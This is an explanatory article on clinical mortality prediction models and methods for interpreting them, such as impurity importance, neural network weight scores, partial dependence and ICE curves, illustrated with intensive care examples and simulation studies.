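# Variable importance and rule ensembles as interpretable alternatives to black-box clinical models

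## Clinical prediction models and two ways to understand them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses variables in a patient's record, such as age, blood tests and vital signs, to estimate how likely the patient is to have or develop a health outcome. Some models are short enough to work out on paper, but others combine so many thousands of numerical conditions that no doctor could retrace how they arrive at a patient's risk. Variable importance and rule ensembles are two ways to address this problem. A variable importance score indicates how much a fitted model, or its accuracy, depends on a particular input. A rule ensemble is a model made of short if-then rules, such as "lactate above 4 and age 70 or over", each with a weight that anyone can read. RuleFit is the main example.

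In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) cite reviews that counted 263 clinical prediction models in obstetrics and 606 for covid-19, and they warn that the studies behind such models often have severe flaws. They advise developers to decide at the start which patients the model is for, what outcome it predicts, where it will be used, who will use it, and what decision it will inform.

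### A model for death in intensive care

Britsch, Britsch and colleagues (2025) give a fairly complete example in *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction*. Their data cover 9,786 adult intensive care stays at a university hospital in Mannheim, Germany, between 2018 and 2022. Every 24 hours, the model uses the past day's record to estimate the patient's probability of dying in the unit within the next 48 hours, for example 6%. On the first day it uses 131 inputs, including blood pressure, lactate (a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues), drug doses and age. From the second day it uses 248, because changes since the day before are added.

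Intensive care beds are scarce, and Britsch and colleagues suggest that a low predicted risk of death could support discharging a patient from the unit, while a high risk could support closer monitoring. They set two risk thresholds, at 2.1% and 20%. In their test data, 45% of patient-days with a predicted risk above 20% were followed by death within 48 hours, compared with fewer than 1% of those below 2.1%. An alarm at the lower threshold would catch 86% of the days that preceded a death, but it would go off about three times a day in a ten-bed unit. An alarm at the higher threshold would go off about every other day, but it would miss more than half of the days that preceded a death.

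Britsch and colleagues found these cut-offs by maximising two statistical indices of classification. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object to that practice in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Their objection seems right, because a threshold should be based on the harms of acting and of failing to act. Intervening at a risk of 10% means accepting up to nine needless interventions for each one that a patient needed. Likewise, 2.1% means accepting about 47, and 20% means accepting four. Forty-seven may be fine if the alarm only prompts a doctor to re-examine the patient, but it would be hard to defend if the alarm led to an invasive procedure. *Practical guide to building machine learning-based clinical prediction models using imbalanced datasets* points out that even a very accurate mortality model is of no use if a high risk doesn't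 change what anyone does.

### The common types of model

Logistic regression is the usual starting point for a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each variable $x_j$ by a coefficient $\beta_j$, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

A positive coefficient means the predicted risk rises with the variable when the other inputs stay the same. If the coefficient for lactate were 0.3, each extra unit of lactate would multiply the odds of death by about 1.35.

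A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. At each branch, the fitting algorithm picks the variable and cut-off that best split the patients into two groups with different outcomes, then repeats the process within each group. A new patient follows the branches to a final group, and the predicted risk is the share of training patients in that group who died.

A single tree is easy to follow but tends to predict less well than many trees combined. A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of trees, each grown on a random resample of the patients, usually with only a few randomly chosen variables available at each split. Gradient boosting grows small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. The Mannheim model uses gradient boosting.

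The lasso is regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. The fitting procedure minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

A variable therefore keeps a nonzero coefficient only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, and many coefficients become exactly zero. Fewer variables remain when $\lambda$ is larger. Liu, Fan and Zou, in *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting 28‐Day Mortality*, used the lasso to pick nine variables for predicting death among stroke patients in intensive care. They then compared six types of model, and plain logistic regression was best at ranking the test patients by risk. In Mannheim, boosting beat the lasso, so neither result settles which type to prefer in general.

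A flexible model can overfit, meaning that it fits the quirks of its training patients and then fails on new ones. Cross-validation guards against this. In tenfold cross-validation, the analyst randomly divides the patients into ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The average result is a fairer estimate of performance than a score on the training patients. Analysts also use cross-validation to choose settings such as $\lambda$. The score of the chosen setting then slightly overstates the model's performance, because the setting was chosen for that score.

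### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

The most common measure of performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If each patient who died is paired with each patient who survived, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the one who died had the higher predicted risk. Suppose two patients died, with predicted risks of 40% and 10%, and three survived, with 20%, 5% and 2%. That makes six pairs. The 40% patient outranks all three survivors and the 10% patient outranks two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

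The Mannheim model had an AUC of 0.909 in tenfold cross-validation, 0.886 on patients held back for testing, and 0.859 on records from a hospital in Boston. Declines like this are common, so the data used to calculate an AUC matter as much as its value.

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although a high-risk patient would then appear safe. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcomes. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of death, about 20 of them should die. If 30 die, the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.5 and the model underestimates the risk.

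In practice, a model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested SAPS II, a points score that hospitals have long used, on American intensive care records. Its AUC was a respectable 0.795, but fewer than half as many patients died as it predicted (a ratio of 0.485). In *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data*, a random forest kept an AUC of 0.78 on 4,878 patients from a separate period but was also poorly calibrated. Analysts can often fix calibration by rescaling the predictions, but rescaling doesn't improve a poor ranking.

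### What makes a model a black box

A black-box model turns inputs into a prediction in a way that a person cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two reasons for this. The function may be too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner may keep it secret.

Zhu and colleagues' random forests for predicting death in intensive care contained about a million parameters, counting every split in every tree. A researcher with the code could print them all and still not understand the models. A model can also be opaque because it is secret. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, which she thinks is probably not complicated at all but which outsiders cannot inspect. A ten-item points score sold to hospitals would be opaque in the same way if the supplier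 withheld the points.

Publication would make the secret points score understandable at once, but not the forest. Researchers do know which variables the forest uses, though, and they can run test cases through it and see the output, which the owner of a secret model may not allow. Some models are both complicated and secret for a commercial reason, since outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a very simple secret model.

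### Reading the model or explaining it afterwards

In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) describe two broad strategies for making predictions understandable. One is to fit an interpretable model, which makes predictions through a structure that a person can read. The other is to use a black box and, after training, apply a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation.

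Zhu and colleagues built a readable model, a table that assigns points for 15 variables. Patients aged 45 or younger get no points for age, and those over 80 get 13. Being on a ventilator adds 9 points. A total of 50 points corresponds to a 12.7% risk of dying in hospital, and 67 points to a 50% risk. A nurse can redo the sum, and a doctor who knows that a patient is on a ventilator for a harmless reason can see how many points it added and discount them. Rule ensembles such as RuleFit are also readable, as long as the list of rules stays short.

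That caveat applies to every type of model. A logistic regression with 300 coefficients or a tree with a thousand branches is hardly readable in practice, even if it is in principle. Rudin therefore treats interpretability as a spectrum that each field has to define for itself.

The best-known post-hoc methods are SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each variable, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one patient. Both explain a prediction made by a separate model, so an explanation can differ from what the model does. How closely the two match is called fidelity. Fidelity is not a concern with a points table, which produces the prediction itself.

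Medical authors often blur the distinction. Britsch and colleagues call their model interpretable because they add SHAP values to it, but the model is a large set of boosted trees. *Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure* also describes boosted trees with SHAP values as interpretable. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, discuss a subtler case, a model for *E. coli* infection in intensive care. Its developers used the lasso to shorten the list of variables, but this did not make the model readable, because they then used the selected variables in a support vector machine, which still needed SHAP to explain it.

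### Three meanings of "which variables matter?"

Doctors who ask which variables matter may want to know which ones this model uses, which ones contain information about the outcome, or which ones cause it. These questions can have quite different answers.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that a variable's importance can depend on whether it is meant to describe the model or the data. They fitted a linear model to survey records on 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. They then computed importance in two ways, both based on the idea behind SHAP. One assigned no importance to body mass index because the model does not contain it, while the other assigned it some because it is correlated with variables in the model.

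Chen and colleagues argue that both answers are correct and that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan needs to know what the lender's model used. A biologist choosing genes for laboratory tests wants every gene that carries information, including those the model skipped. The lasso routinely skips variables. When two blood tests carry much the same information, it may keep one and set the other's coefficient to zero. The discarded test then has no importance in the model, though it may be nearly as informative as the one that was kept.

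A variable can be important in a prediction model without causing the outcome. Among the top variables in the Mannheim model is the dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure in patients whose circulation is failing. Doctors give the most to the sickest patients, so a high dose is associated with a high risk of death whether or not the drug does any harm. Anyone who read the ranking as a list of causes might withhold a treatment that keeps people alive. Rudin notes that importance in a predictive model does not reflect a causal relationship, and Zhang and colleagues say the same of SHAP. This is not a defect in the model, and Efthimiou and colleagues accept predictors that are not causes, though they expect these to work less well in new settings. But an importance score can only describe a model or the associations in the data. To learn what would happen if doctors changed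 the dose, researchers need a randomised trial or explicit assumptions about what affects what.

Importance scores can also be used with either route to understanding. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, list existing scores for regression, trees, forests, boosting and neural networks, and add one that works for any model that returns predictions. Both a points table and a forest with a million parameters can therefore have an importance ranking, but the ranking does not make the forest readable. Many scores measure only the size of a variable's influence, so lactate could get the same score in a model where risk rises with lactate and in one where it falls just as steeply. A high rank for lactate also does not show at what level the risk begins to rise, or whether it rises faster in older patients.

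## Importance scores taken from a model's coefficients, splits and weights

Fitting a model produces numbers that an analyst can turn into importance scores with almost no extra work. A regression has coefficients, a tree has a record of how much each split improved the fit, and a neural network has connection weights. Much statistical software prints these scores by default, so they are often the first ranking of variables a research team sees.

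### Coefficients and t-statistics

A raw coefficient is a poor importance score because its size depends on the units. If a logistic regression has a coefficient of 0.04 per year of age, the same model with age in decades has a coefficient of 0.4. The standardised coefficient removes the units by multiplying each coefficient by its variable's standard deviation. If age has a standard deviation of 15 years, its score is 0.6. Lactate, with a coefficient of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2, also scores 0.6. The score still depends on who the patients are. In a ward that admits only people over 70, age varies less and scores lower, even if each extra year adds just as much risk.

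The other common score is the absolute t-statistic, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error, ignoring the sign:

$$|t_j| = \frac{|\hat\beta_j|}{\text{standard error of } \hat\beta_j}$$

A variable's t-statistic measures how clearly the data separate its coefficient from zero, not how far the variable moves a prediction. Four times as many patients would roughly double the t-statistic of every variable that has an effect. Correlation between variables lowers their t-statistics. In a linear regression on two blood tests with a correlation of 0.9, each standard error is about 2.3 times what it would be if the tests were uncorrelated. Both tests can then look unimportant, even though the model would predict much worse if both were removed.

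Greenwell and colleagues point out that the t-statistic becomes less useful when a variable enters several terms, and the standardised coefficient has the same problem. Suppose lactate interacts with age, and the part of the log-odds that involves lactate is

$$0.02 \times \text{lactate} + 0.004 \times \text{lactate} \times \text{age}$$

Lactate's coefficient of 0.02 is the effect of one unit of lactate at age zero, which is of no interest in an adult unit. At age 70 the effect is 0.02 + 0.28 = 0.30. If the analyst records age as years above 70 instead, lactate's own coefficient becomes 0.30, fifteen times larger. Its t-statistic also changes, but every patient's predicted risk stays the same. An analyst can test all the lactate terms together for a single figure, but the interaction then counts towards both lactate and age.

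### What a split is worth

For trees, the usual score is based on how well each split separates patients who died from patients who survived. The Gini impurity of a group in which a share $p$ died is

$$1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$$

It is zero when everyone had the same outcome and 0.5 when half died.

If 40 of 100 patients died, their impurity is 1 − 0.16 − 0.36 = 0.48. Suppose a split on lactate divides them into two groups of 50, with 30 deaths in the first and 10 in the second. The first group has an impurity of 0.48 and the second 0.32, so the average is 0.40 and the split lowers impurity by 0.08. All of the reduction comes from the second group, since a group with 60% deaths is as mixed as one with 40%.

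Now suppose the tree splits the first group again, at a higher lactate level, into 25 patients with 20 deaths and 25 with 10. Impurity in that group falls from 0.48 to 0.40. Only half of the patients are in the group, so this split counts for 0.04, and lactate's total for the tree is 0.12. In general, the importance of variable $x_j$ in a tree is

$$\sum_{\text{splits } m \text{ on } x_j} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\Delta_m$$

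where $n_m$ is the number of patients reaching the split, $n$ is the number in the whole tree, and $\Delta_m$ is the fall in impurity. The score for a forest is the average over its trees. If lactate scores 0.12 in one tree, 0.06 in a second and zero in a third that never uses it, its score for the three is 0.06. When the outcome is a number, such as length of stay, the variance takes the place of Gini impurity.

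This score goes by several names, including Gini importance and mean decrease in impurity. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, note that it is the default for almost every tree-based model in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, proved that a variable's total, divided by the starting impurity, is the share of the variation in the outcome that its splits explain on their own. For lactate, this share is 0.12/0.48, or 25%. However, it is calculated on the same patients used to grow the tree, which causes problems.

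### Why impurity importance favours some variables

The bias comes from searching for the best split at each branch. A yes-or-no variable such as ventilation can divide the patients in only one way. An unordered variable with four categories can divide them in seven ways, one with ten categories in 511, and a blood test can have nearly as many cut-offs as there are patients. A variable with more possible splits is more likely to fit the training patients well by chance.

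Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, demonstrated the effect with simulated data. Each data set had 120 records, a yes-or-no outcome and five variables, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, none of the variables was related to the outcome, so a fair score would have rated them equally. Over 1,000 runs, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous variable and those with many categories. In the second experiment, the two-category variable was related to the outcome, which occurred in 30% of one category and 70% of the other, but impurity importance still failed to identify that variable as relevant.

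More data help only up to a point. Zhou and Hooker repeated the exercise with 1,000 records and gradually strengthened the variable that truly affected the outcome. With a yes-or-no outcome, the variable's correlation with the outcome had to exceed about 0.2 before it ranked first. With a numerical outcome, the gap between its two categories had to exceed about 0.6 standard deviations of the noise. They warn that sex could rank below age simply because it has only two values. In intensive care data, ventilation could rank below lactate for the same reason, so a yes-or-no variable's low default ranking is weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

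The score also rises when a tree fits noise. A split can lower the impurity of the training patients or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so useless splits add to a variable's score. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much they add when the tree's structure is fixed in advance. Each split adds $\sigma^2/n$ on average, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $n$ is the number of training patients. If the outcome were pure noise and a tree split 20 times on one variable among 100 patients, that variable would appear to explain about 20% of the variation. The figure should be higher in real trees, because the algorithm chooses the splits that fit the noise best. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved a limit on the total importance that irrelevant variables can receive. The limit rises with the depth of the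 trees and falls as the smallest allowed group gets larger, so irrelevant variables can score highest in the deep trees that forests normally use.

Impurity importance also underrates correlated variables, because the same splits are divided among them. In another simulation by Agarwal and colleagues, where the signal was weak and the true variables were strongly correlated with one another, impurity importance ranked unrelated variables above them. Clinical data contain many correlated measurements, so this may matter as much as the number of cut-offs.

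The score correctly records which variables the forest used in training, but it is not evidence that those variables carry information about new patients.

### Repairs

Strobl and colleagues built a forest that chooses the variable for each split with a statistical test that accounts for how many categories each variable has. It also samples patients without replacement, because including some patients two or three times exaggerates chance associations. They measured importance by permutation, which shuffles a variable's values and records the rise in error. With the weakest signal they tried, the new forest ranked the true variable first in 37% of runs, compared with 19% for a standard forest using the same measure. With the strongest signal, the figures were 99% and 93%. The new forest also misclassified fewer test cases at the strongest signal, 34% compared with 40% for the standard forest,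 so the bias can damage predictions as well as rankings.

In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) grew the usual trees but also let them split on copies of each variable with the values shuffled among the patients. A split on a copy can only reflect chance, so its impurity decrease is subtracted from the real variable's score. On genetic data from 364 people with 380,157 variants, this took about nine minutes, while permutation importance took six hours. Splits on the copies can make the forest less accurate, so they recommend growing a separate forest for prediction, which means the importance scores don't describe the forest used on patients.

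A third approach uses the patients left out of each tree's random resample, roughly a third of the total. Li and colleagues add up how far the splits on a variable move each left-out patient's prediction, and check whether those movements agree with the outcomes. Splits that fitted noise move predictions in the wrong direction about as often as the right one, so their contributions to the score tend to cancel. Recomputing the impurity decreases on the left-out patients alone hardly helps, because any difference in death rates between two groups lowers impurity, even if it runs in the opposite direction to the difference in the training patients. Zhou and Hooker combine impurity in the training and left-out patients, and prove that a variable with no predictive power then has an expected score of zero.

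Li and colleagues compared these scores on 1,000 simulated records with 50 variables, five of which affected the outcome. They picked the five from the variables that could take the fewest values, the hardest case for impurity importance. The AUCs below come from pairing each relevant variable with each irrelevant one.

| Score | Yes-or-no outcome, deep trees | Numerical outcome, deep trees | Yes-or-no outcome, shallow trees |
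|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Impurity recomputed on left-out patients | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Nembrini and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Strobl and colleagues' forest | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Zhou and Hooker | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

An AUC of 0.12 means that an irrelevant variable scored higher than a relevant one in 88% of pairs, which is far worse than guessing. Requiring at least 100 records in every final group raised the ordinary score's AUC to 0.63 without any new formula. In the middle column, where the noise had 100 times the variance of the signal, even the best repair was barely better than chance, because removing the bias doesn't supply information that the data lack.

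MDI+, from Agarwal and colleagues, goes further and refits the model. It starts from the fact that a tree is equivalent to a linear regression whose inputs are the tree's splits. The method has four steps:

1. Add each original variable to the splits made on it, so that a smooth trend needs fewer splits.
2. Fit a penalised regression to all of these terms, using logistic regression for a yes-or-no outcome.
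3. Predict each patient's outcome from one variable's terms alone, with all other terms held at their averages and coefficients estimated without that patient.
4. Score the variable by how well these predictions match the outcomes, and average over the trees.

In simulations built on real data sets, MDI+ often separated relevant from irrelevant variables more than 10% better, by AUC, than its closest competitor. Agarwal and colleagues also used it to find genes that predict how 472 cancer cell lines respond to 24 drugs, repeating the analysis on 32 random divisions of the data. For 22 of the drugs, MDI+ had the fewest different genes in its top ten across the repeats. It ranked *MDM2*, a known predictor of response to one drug, 17th out of 5,000 genes, while ordinary impurity importance ranked it 35th. Stable rankings can still be wrong, so the simulations are the better evidence. The MDI+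 scores describe the refitted regressions, so a hospital that keeps using the original forest would have scores for a different model.

### Weights in a neural network

A simple neural network passes the inputs through a layer of hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds an offset and bends the result with a curve. The output is a weighted sum of the units. Write $w_{ij}$ for the weight from variable $i$ to unit $j$, and $v_j$ for the weight from unit $j$ to the output. The two best-known scores are

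$$\text{Garson}_i \propto \sum_j \frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k |w_{kj}|}\,|v_j| \qquad\qquad \text{Olden}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j$$

For each hidden unit, Garson's method multiplies each variable's share of the absolute incoming weight by the absolute outgoing weight. It then adds up the results for each variable and rescales the totals to sum to 100%. Olden's method multiplies the signed weights along each path from a variable to the output and adds the products, so it also gives the direction of the variable's effect.

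Garson's and Olden's methods can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a network has two hidden units with output weights of 1 and −1. Age has a weight of 2 into both, while lactate has a weight of 1 into the first and −1 into the second. Garson's method gives age 67% and lactate 33%. Olden's gives age 2 − 2 = 0 and lactate 1 + 1 = 2. If the hidden units were linear, Olden's answer would be right, because age would cancel out of the prediction. If they were nonlinear and had different offsets, age could raise the predicted risk over part of its range and lower it over another. Olden's score for age would still be zero, because the formula, like Garson's, leaves out the offsets and the nonlinearity.

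*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) tested such scores on simulated data with a known ranking of the variables. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for the Olden method and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others. Garson's method, which ecologists used most, performed worst.

Greenwell and colleagues got a less flattering result for both on a standard test problem devised by the statistician Jerome Friedman. It has ten independent variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, but only five affect the outcome:

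$$y = 5x_5 + 10x_4 + 20\left(x_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + 10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2) + \text{noise}$$

Greenwell and colleagues fitted a network with eight hidden units to 500 simulated records, and it explained 94% of the variation in cross-validation. Garson's method nevertheless ranked $x_8$, which is absent from the formula used to simulate the data, above $x_5$, which is in it. Olden's method ranked $x_{10}$, also absent, above $x_2$, which is in the formula. A score based on partial dependence ranked the five true variables first in the same network, so the fault seems to lie in the weight-based methods rather than the fit. However, this was one network on one data set, and Greenwell and colleagues were promoting the partial dependence score. The result shows that the weight-based methods can fail on a well-fitted network, but not how often they do.

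Medical researchers use both methods. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* extended Garson's method to networks with two hidden layers. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* applied Olden's method to gene activity, but acknowledged that no importance method for neural networks is a gold standard.

### Scores that cannot be compared

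Suppose a hospital fits a logistic regression, a forest and a neural network to the same patients. Lactate might get a t-statistic of 8, an impurity decrease of 0.06 and a Garson share of 21%. These numbers cannot show which model relies on lactate most, because they measure different things. Rescaling each list so that its top variable scores 100 does not make them comparable. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* warns against comparing Olden scores between models, even when both are neural networks. When Greenwell and colleagues combined a random forest and a boosted model to predict house prices, each model had its own importance scores, but there was no logical way to merge them into a score for the combined model.

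## Importance measured by how much a partial dependence curve varies

Greenwell and colleagues base their importance score only on a model's predictions, so it can be applied to regressions, forests and neural networks despite their different internal structures. The analyst sets one variable to the same value for every patient, repeats this across a range of values, and measures how much the average prediction varies.

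### From a curve to a score

Partial dependence is the model's average prediction after the analyst sets one variable to a chosen value for every patient. For variable $x_j$ and value $v$, it is

$$\bar f_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f(v,\, x_{i,-j})$$

where $\hat f$ is the fitted model, $n$ is the number of patients, and $x_{i,-j}$ stands for patient $i$'s values on all the other variables. For lactate, the analyst follows these steps:

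1. Choose a grid of lactate values, such as every value in the training data or only the deciles.
2. Copy the data and replace every patient's lactate with the first grid value.
3. Run the model on the altered copy and average the predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other grid values.

Plotting the averages against the grid values gives a partial dependence plot. Here is an invented example with three patients and three grid values:

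| Predicted risk of death | Lactate set to 1 | Lactate set to 3 | Lactate set to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 50 | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Patient aged 70 | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| Patient aged 80 | 13% | 23% | 33% |
| Average (partial dependence) | 9% | 15% | 21% |

A numerical variable's score is the standard deviation of its partial dependence values over the $k$ grid points:

$$\text{score}(x_j) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\left(\bar f_j(v_m) - \text{mean of the curve}\right)^2}$$

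In the example, the score for lactate is 6 percentage points. A flat curve scores zero.

For a categorical variable, the score is the highest partial dependence value minus the lowest, divided by four, which roughly estimates a standard deviation. Dividing by four can affect the ranking. If the average predicted risk is 8% with every patient off the ventilator and 16% with every patient on it, ventilation scores 2 points. But if half of the patients are on a ventilator, the actual standard deviation is 4 points, so the formula halves ventilation's importance relative to a blood test.

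Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009) had already proposed a closely related score in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*. They take the expected prediction for patients who have a given value and use its standard deviation across all patients, so common values count for more than rare ones. If ventilation were unrelated to the other inputs, it would score 4 points when half the patients are ventilated and 2.4 when a tenth are.

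The two scores can differ greatly when variables are correlated. Suppose a linear model uses lactate but not bicarbonate, and the two have a correlation of −0.8. Changing bicarbonate does not affect the predictions, so its partial dependence score is zero. But patients with low bicarbonate tend to have high lactate and therefore high predictions, so Zien and colleagues' measure gives bicarbonate 80% of lactate's score. As in Chen and colleagues' body mass index example, the partial dependence score describes the model, while the older measure also reflects associations in the data. The older measure is harder to compute because it requires the joint distribution of the inputs. Zien and colleagues say that computing it is infeasible in general without simplifying assumptions, such as normally distributed inputs.

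### Checks against known answers

Greenwell and colleagues first tried the score on a linear model, where the right answer is easy to work out:

$$Y = 1 + 3X_1 - 5X_2 + \text{noise}$$

The two inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so each has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12}$. Averaging over $X_2$ gives a partial dependence of $-1.5 + 3X_1$, and averaging over $X_1$ gives $2.5 - 5X_2$. The true scores are therefore $3/\sqrt{12} = 0.87$ for $X_1$ and $5/\sqrt{12} = 1.44$ for $X_2$.

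From 1,000 simulated records, Greenwell and colleagues report importance estimates of 1.48 for $X_1$ and 0.90 for $X_2$. The labels must be swapped, because the paper gives the ratio of $X_2$'s score to $X_1$'s as 1.65, which is only possible if 1.48 belongs to $X_2$. With the labels corrected, both estimates are within about 4% of their true values.

In this simple case, t-statistics would give the same ranking. Partial dependence has an advantage when a variable enters several terms. In the earlier example where lactate interacts with age, lactate's coefficient depended on how the analyst recorded age, but its partial dependence does not. If the average age is 65, the slope of lactate's partial dependence on the log-odds scale is 0.02 + 0.004 × 65 = 0.28 when age is recorded in years, and 0.30 − 0.004 × 5 = 0.28 when age is recorded as years above 70.

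After the score worked well with a neural network on Friedman's test problem, Greenwell and Boehmke (2020) tried it on the same problem with projection pursuit regression, a flexible model that adds up smooth curves. For this test, reported in *Variable Importance Plots*, they used vip, their free package for computing importance scores. The package's current guide, also called *Variable importance plots*, applies the score to a single decision tree. The exact scores in the table follow from Friedman's formula.

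| Variable | Exact score | Projection pursuit regression | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_4$ | 2.89 | 2.93 | 2.77 |
| $x_2$ | 2.17 | 2.05 | 1.79 |
| $x_1$ | 2.17 | 2.04 | 1.56 |
| $x_3$ | 1.49 | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| $x_5$ | 1.44 | 1.53 | 0.90 |
| $x_6$ to $x_{10}$ | 0 | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0 |

The smooth model's scores were all close to the exact ones, although it swapped the order of $x_3$ and $x_5$, which were nearly tied. The tree gave $x_3$ barely a quarter of its exact score, probably because a single tree captures $x_3$'s U-shaped effect poorly. Permutation importance and SHAP ranked the five variables in the same order for that tree, so agreement between methods does not show that a model fits well.

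Greenwell and colleagues also used the score on house sales in Ames, Iowa, where nobody knows the true ranking of the variables. Their boosted trees explained about 92% of the variation in log price in cross-validation. Overall quality, neighbourhood and living area were the top three variables under both the partial dependence score and the trees' own split-based score, but the second and third were swapped.

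They then scored a stacked model, which combines the boosted trees and a random forest by fitting a further model to their predictions. The same three variables again ranked highest. In another test, an automated system stacked dozens of models to predict the noise of an aerofoil in decibels. Frequency scored 5.5 and the angle of attack 0.5. These examples show that the method is practical for complicated models, but can't establish whether the rankings are right.

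### When opposite effects cancel

The main weakness of this measure is that it can give a score of zero to inputs that affect the prediction. This happens in the model $f = x_1 x_2$ when the two inputs are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The partial dependence on $x_1$ is $x_1$ times the average of $x_2$. That average is zero, so the curve is flat and $x_1$ scores zero. By symmetry, $x_2$ also scores zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on these two inputs and ranges from −1 to 1.

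Exact cancellation occurs only in special cases. If the inputs ran from 0 to 1 instead, each curve would have a slope of 1/2. Partial cancellation is probably more common, and it lowers a variable's score without warning. In a standard test function used in *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bastian and Rabitz, 2018), one input has a perfectly flat curve, although its interaction with another input accounts for 24% of the variation in the output.

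*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed plotting a curve for each patient before averaging. This individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the patient's prediction changes as the analyst varies one input and keeps the patient's other values fixed. Each patient row in the lactate table is an ICE curve, and the partial dependence curve is their average. In the product model, the ICE curve for $x_1$ is a line with slope 0.8 for a patient with $x_2 = 0.8$ and slope $-0.8$ for a patient with $x_2 = -0.8$. If the effect of $x_1$ were the same for everyone, all the lines would be parallel.

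Goldstein and colleagues fitted a flexible model to data from 156 patients in a depression trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The model used the treatment and 37 other variables to predict a depression score after 15 weeks. The partial dependence on treatment was flat, so its importance score would be close to zero. But switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted depression score by between −3 and +3 points, depending on the patient, a range that Goldstein and colleagues call highly clinically significant. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with paroxetine, so an importance score near zero would badly mislead a doctor choosing between the treatments.

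The pattern could still be noise, so Goldstein and colleagues tested it. They simulated 19 data sets in which the treatment effect did not depend on the patient's other characteristics, refitted the model to each, and placed the real plot among the 19 artificial ones. A random guess would pick out the real plot one time in 20. Goldstein and colleagues judged the real plot clearly identifiable, but they had already seen it, and 156 patients is a small sample for 38 inputs. The result is a good reason to look for an interaction in new patients, but not to choose treatments by marital status.

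ICE curves can also fix this problem with the score. Greenwell and Boehmke calculate the standard deviation of each patient's curve and average the results, so rising and falling curves no longer cancel. In the product model, each input then scores 0.29 instead of zero. In the lactate table, the three patients' standard deviations are 2, 6 and 10 points. They average 6, the same score as before, because all three curves rise steadily. Greenwell and Boehmke think it is "probably safest" to always use ICE curves for this kind of score. The ICE score is never lower than the ordinary one, but random wiggles in individual curves don't cancel either, so irrelevant variables may score higher in a noisy model. The ICE score also doesn't identify which other variable makes the patients' curves differ. Greenwell and colleagues have a separate statistic for interactions between pairs of variables.

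ICE plots become unreadable when thousands of curves overlap. To address this, *VINE* (Britton, 2019) groups similar curves and describes the patients in each group with a short condition.

### Predictions for patients who could not exist

When inputs are correlated, setting one of them to the same value for everyone creates unrealistic records. Britton gives the example of health records that include both children and adults. A partial dependence curve for height would require predictions for young children who are six feet tall. The training data include no such patients, so the model's predictions for them may be absurd, but these predictions count as much in the average as any others.

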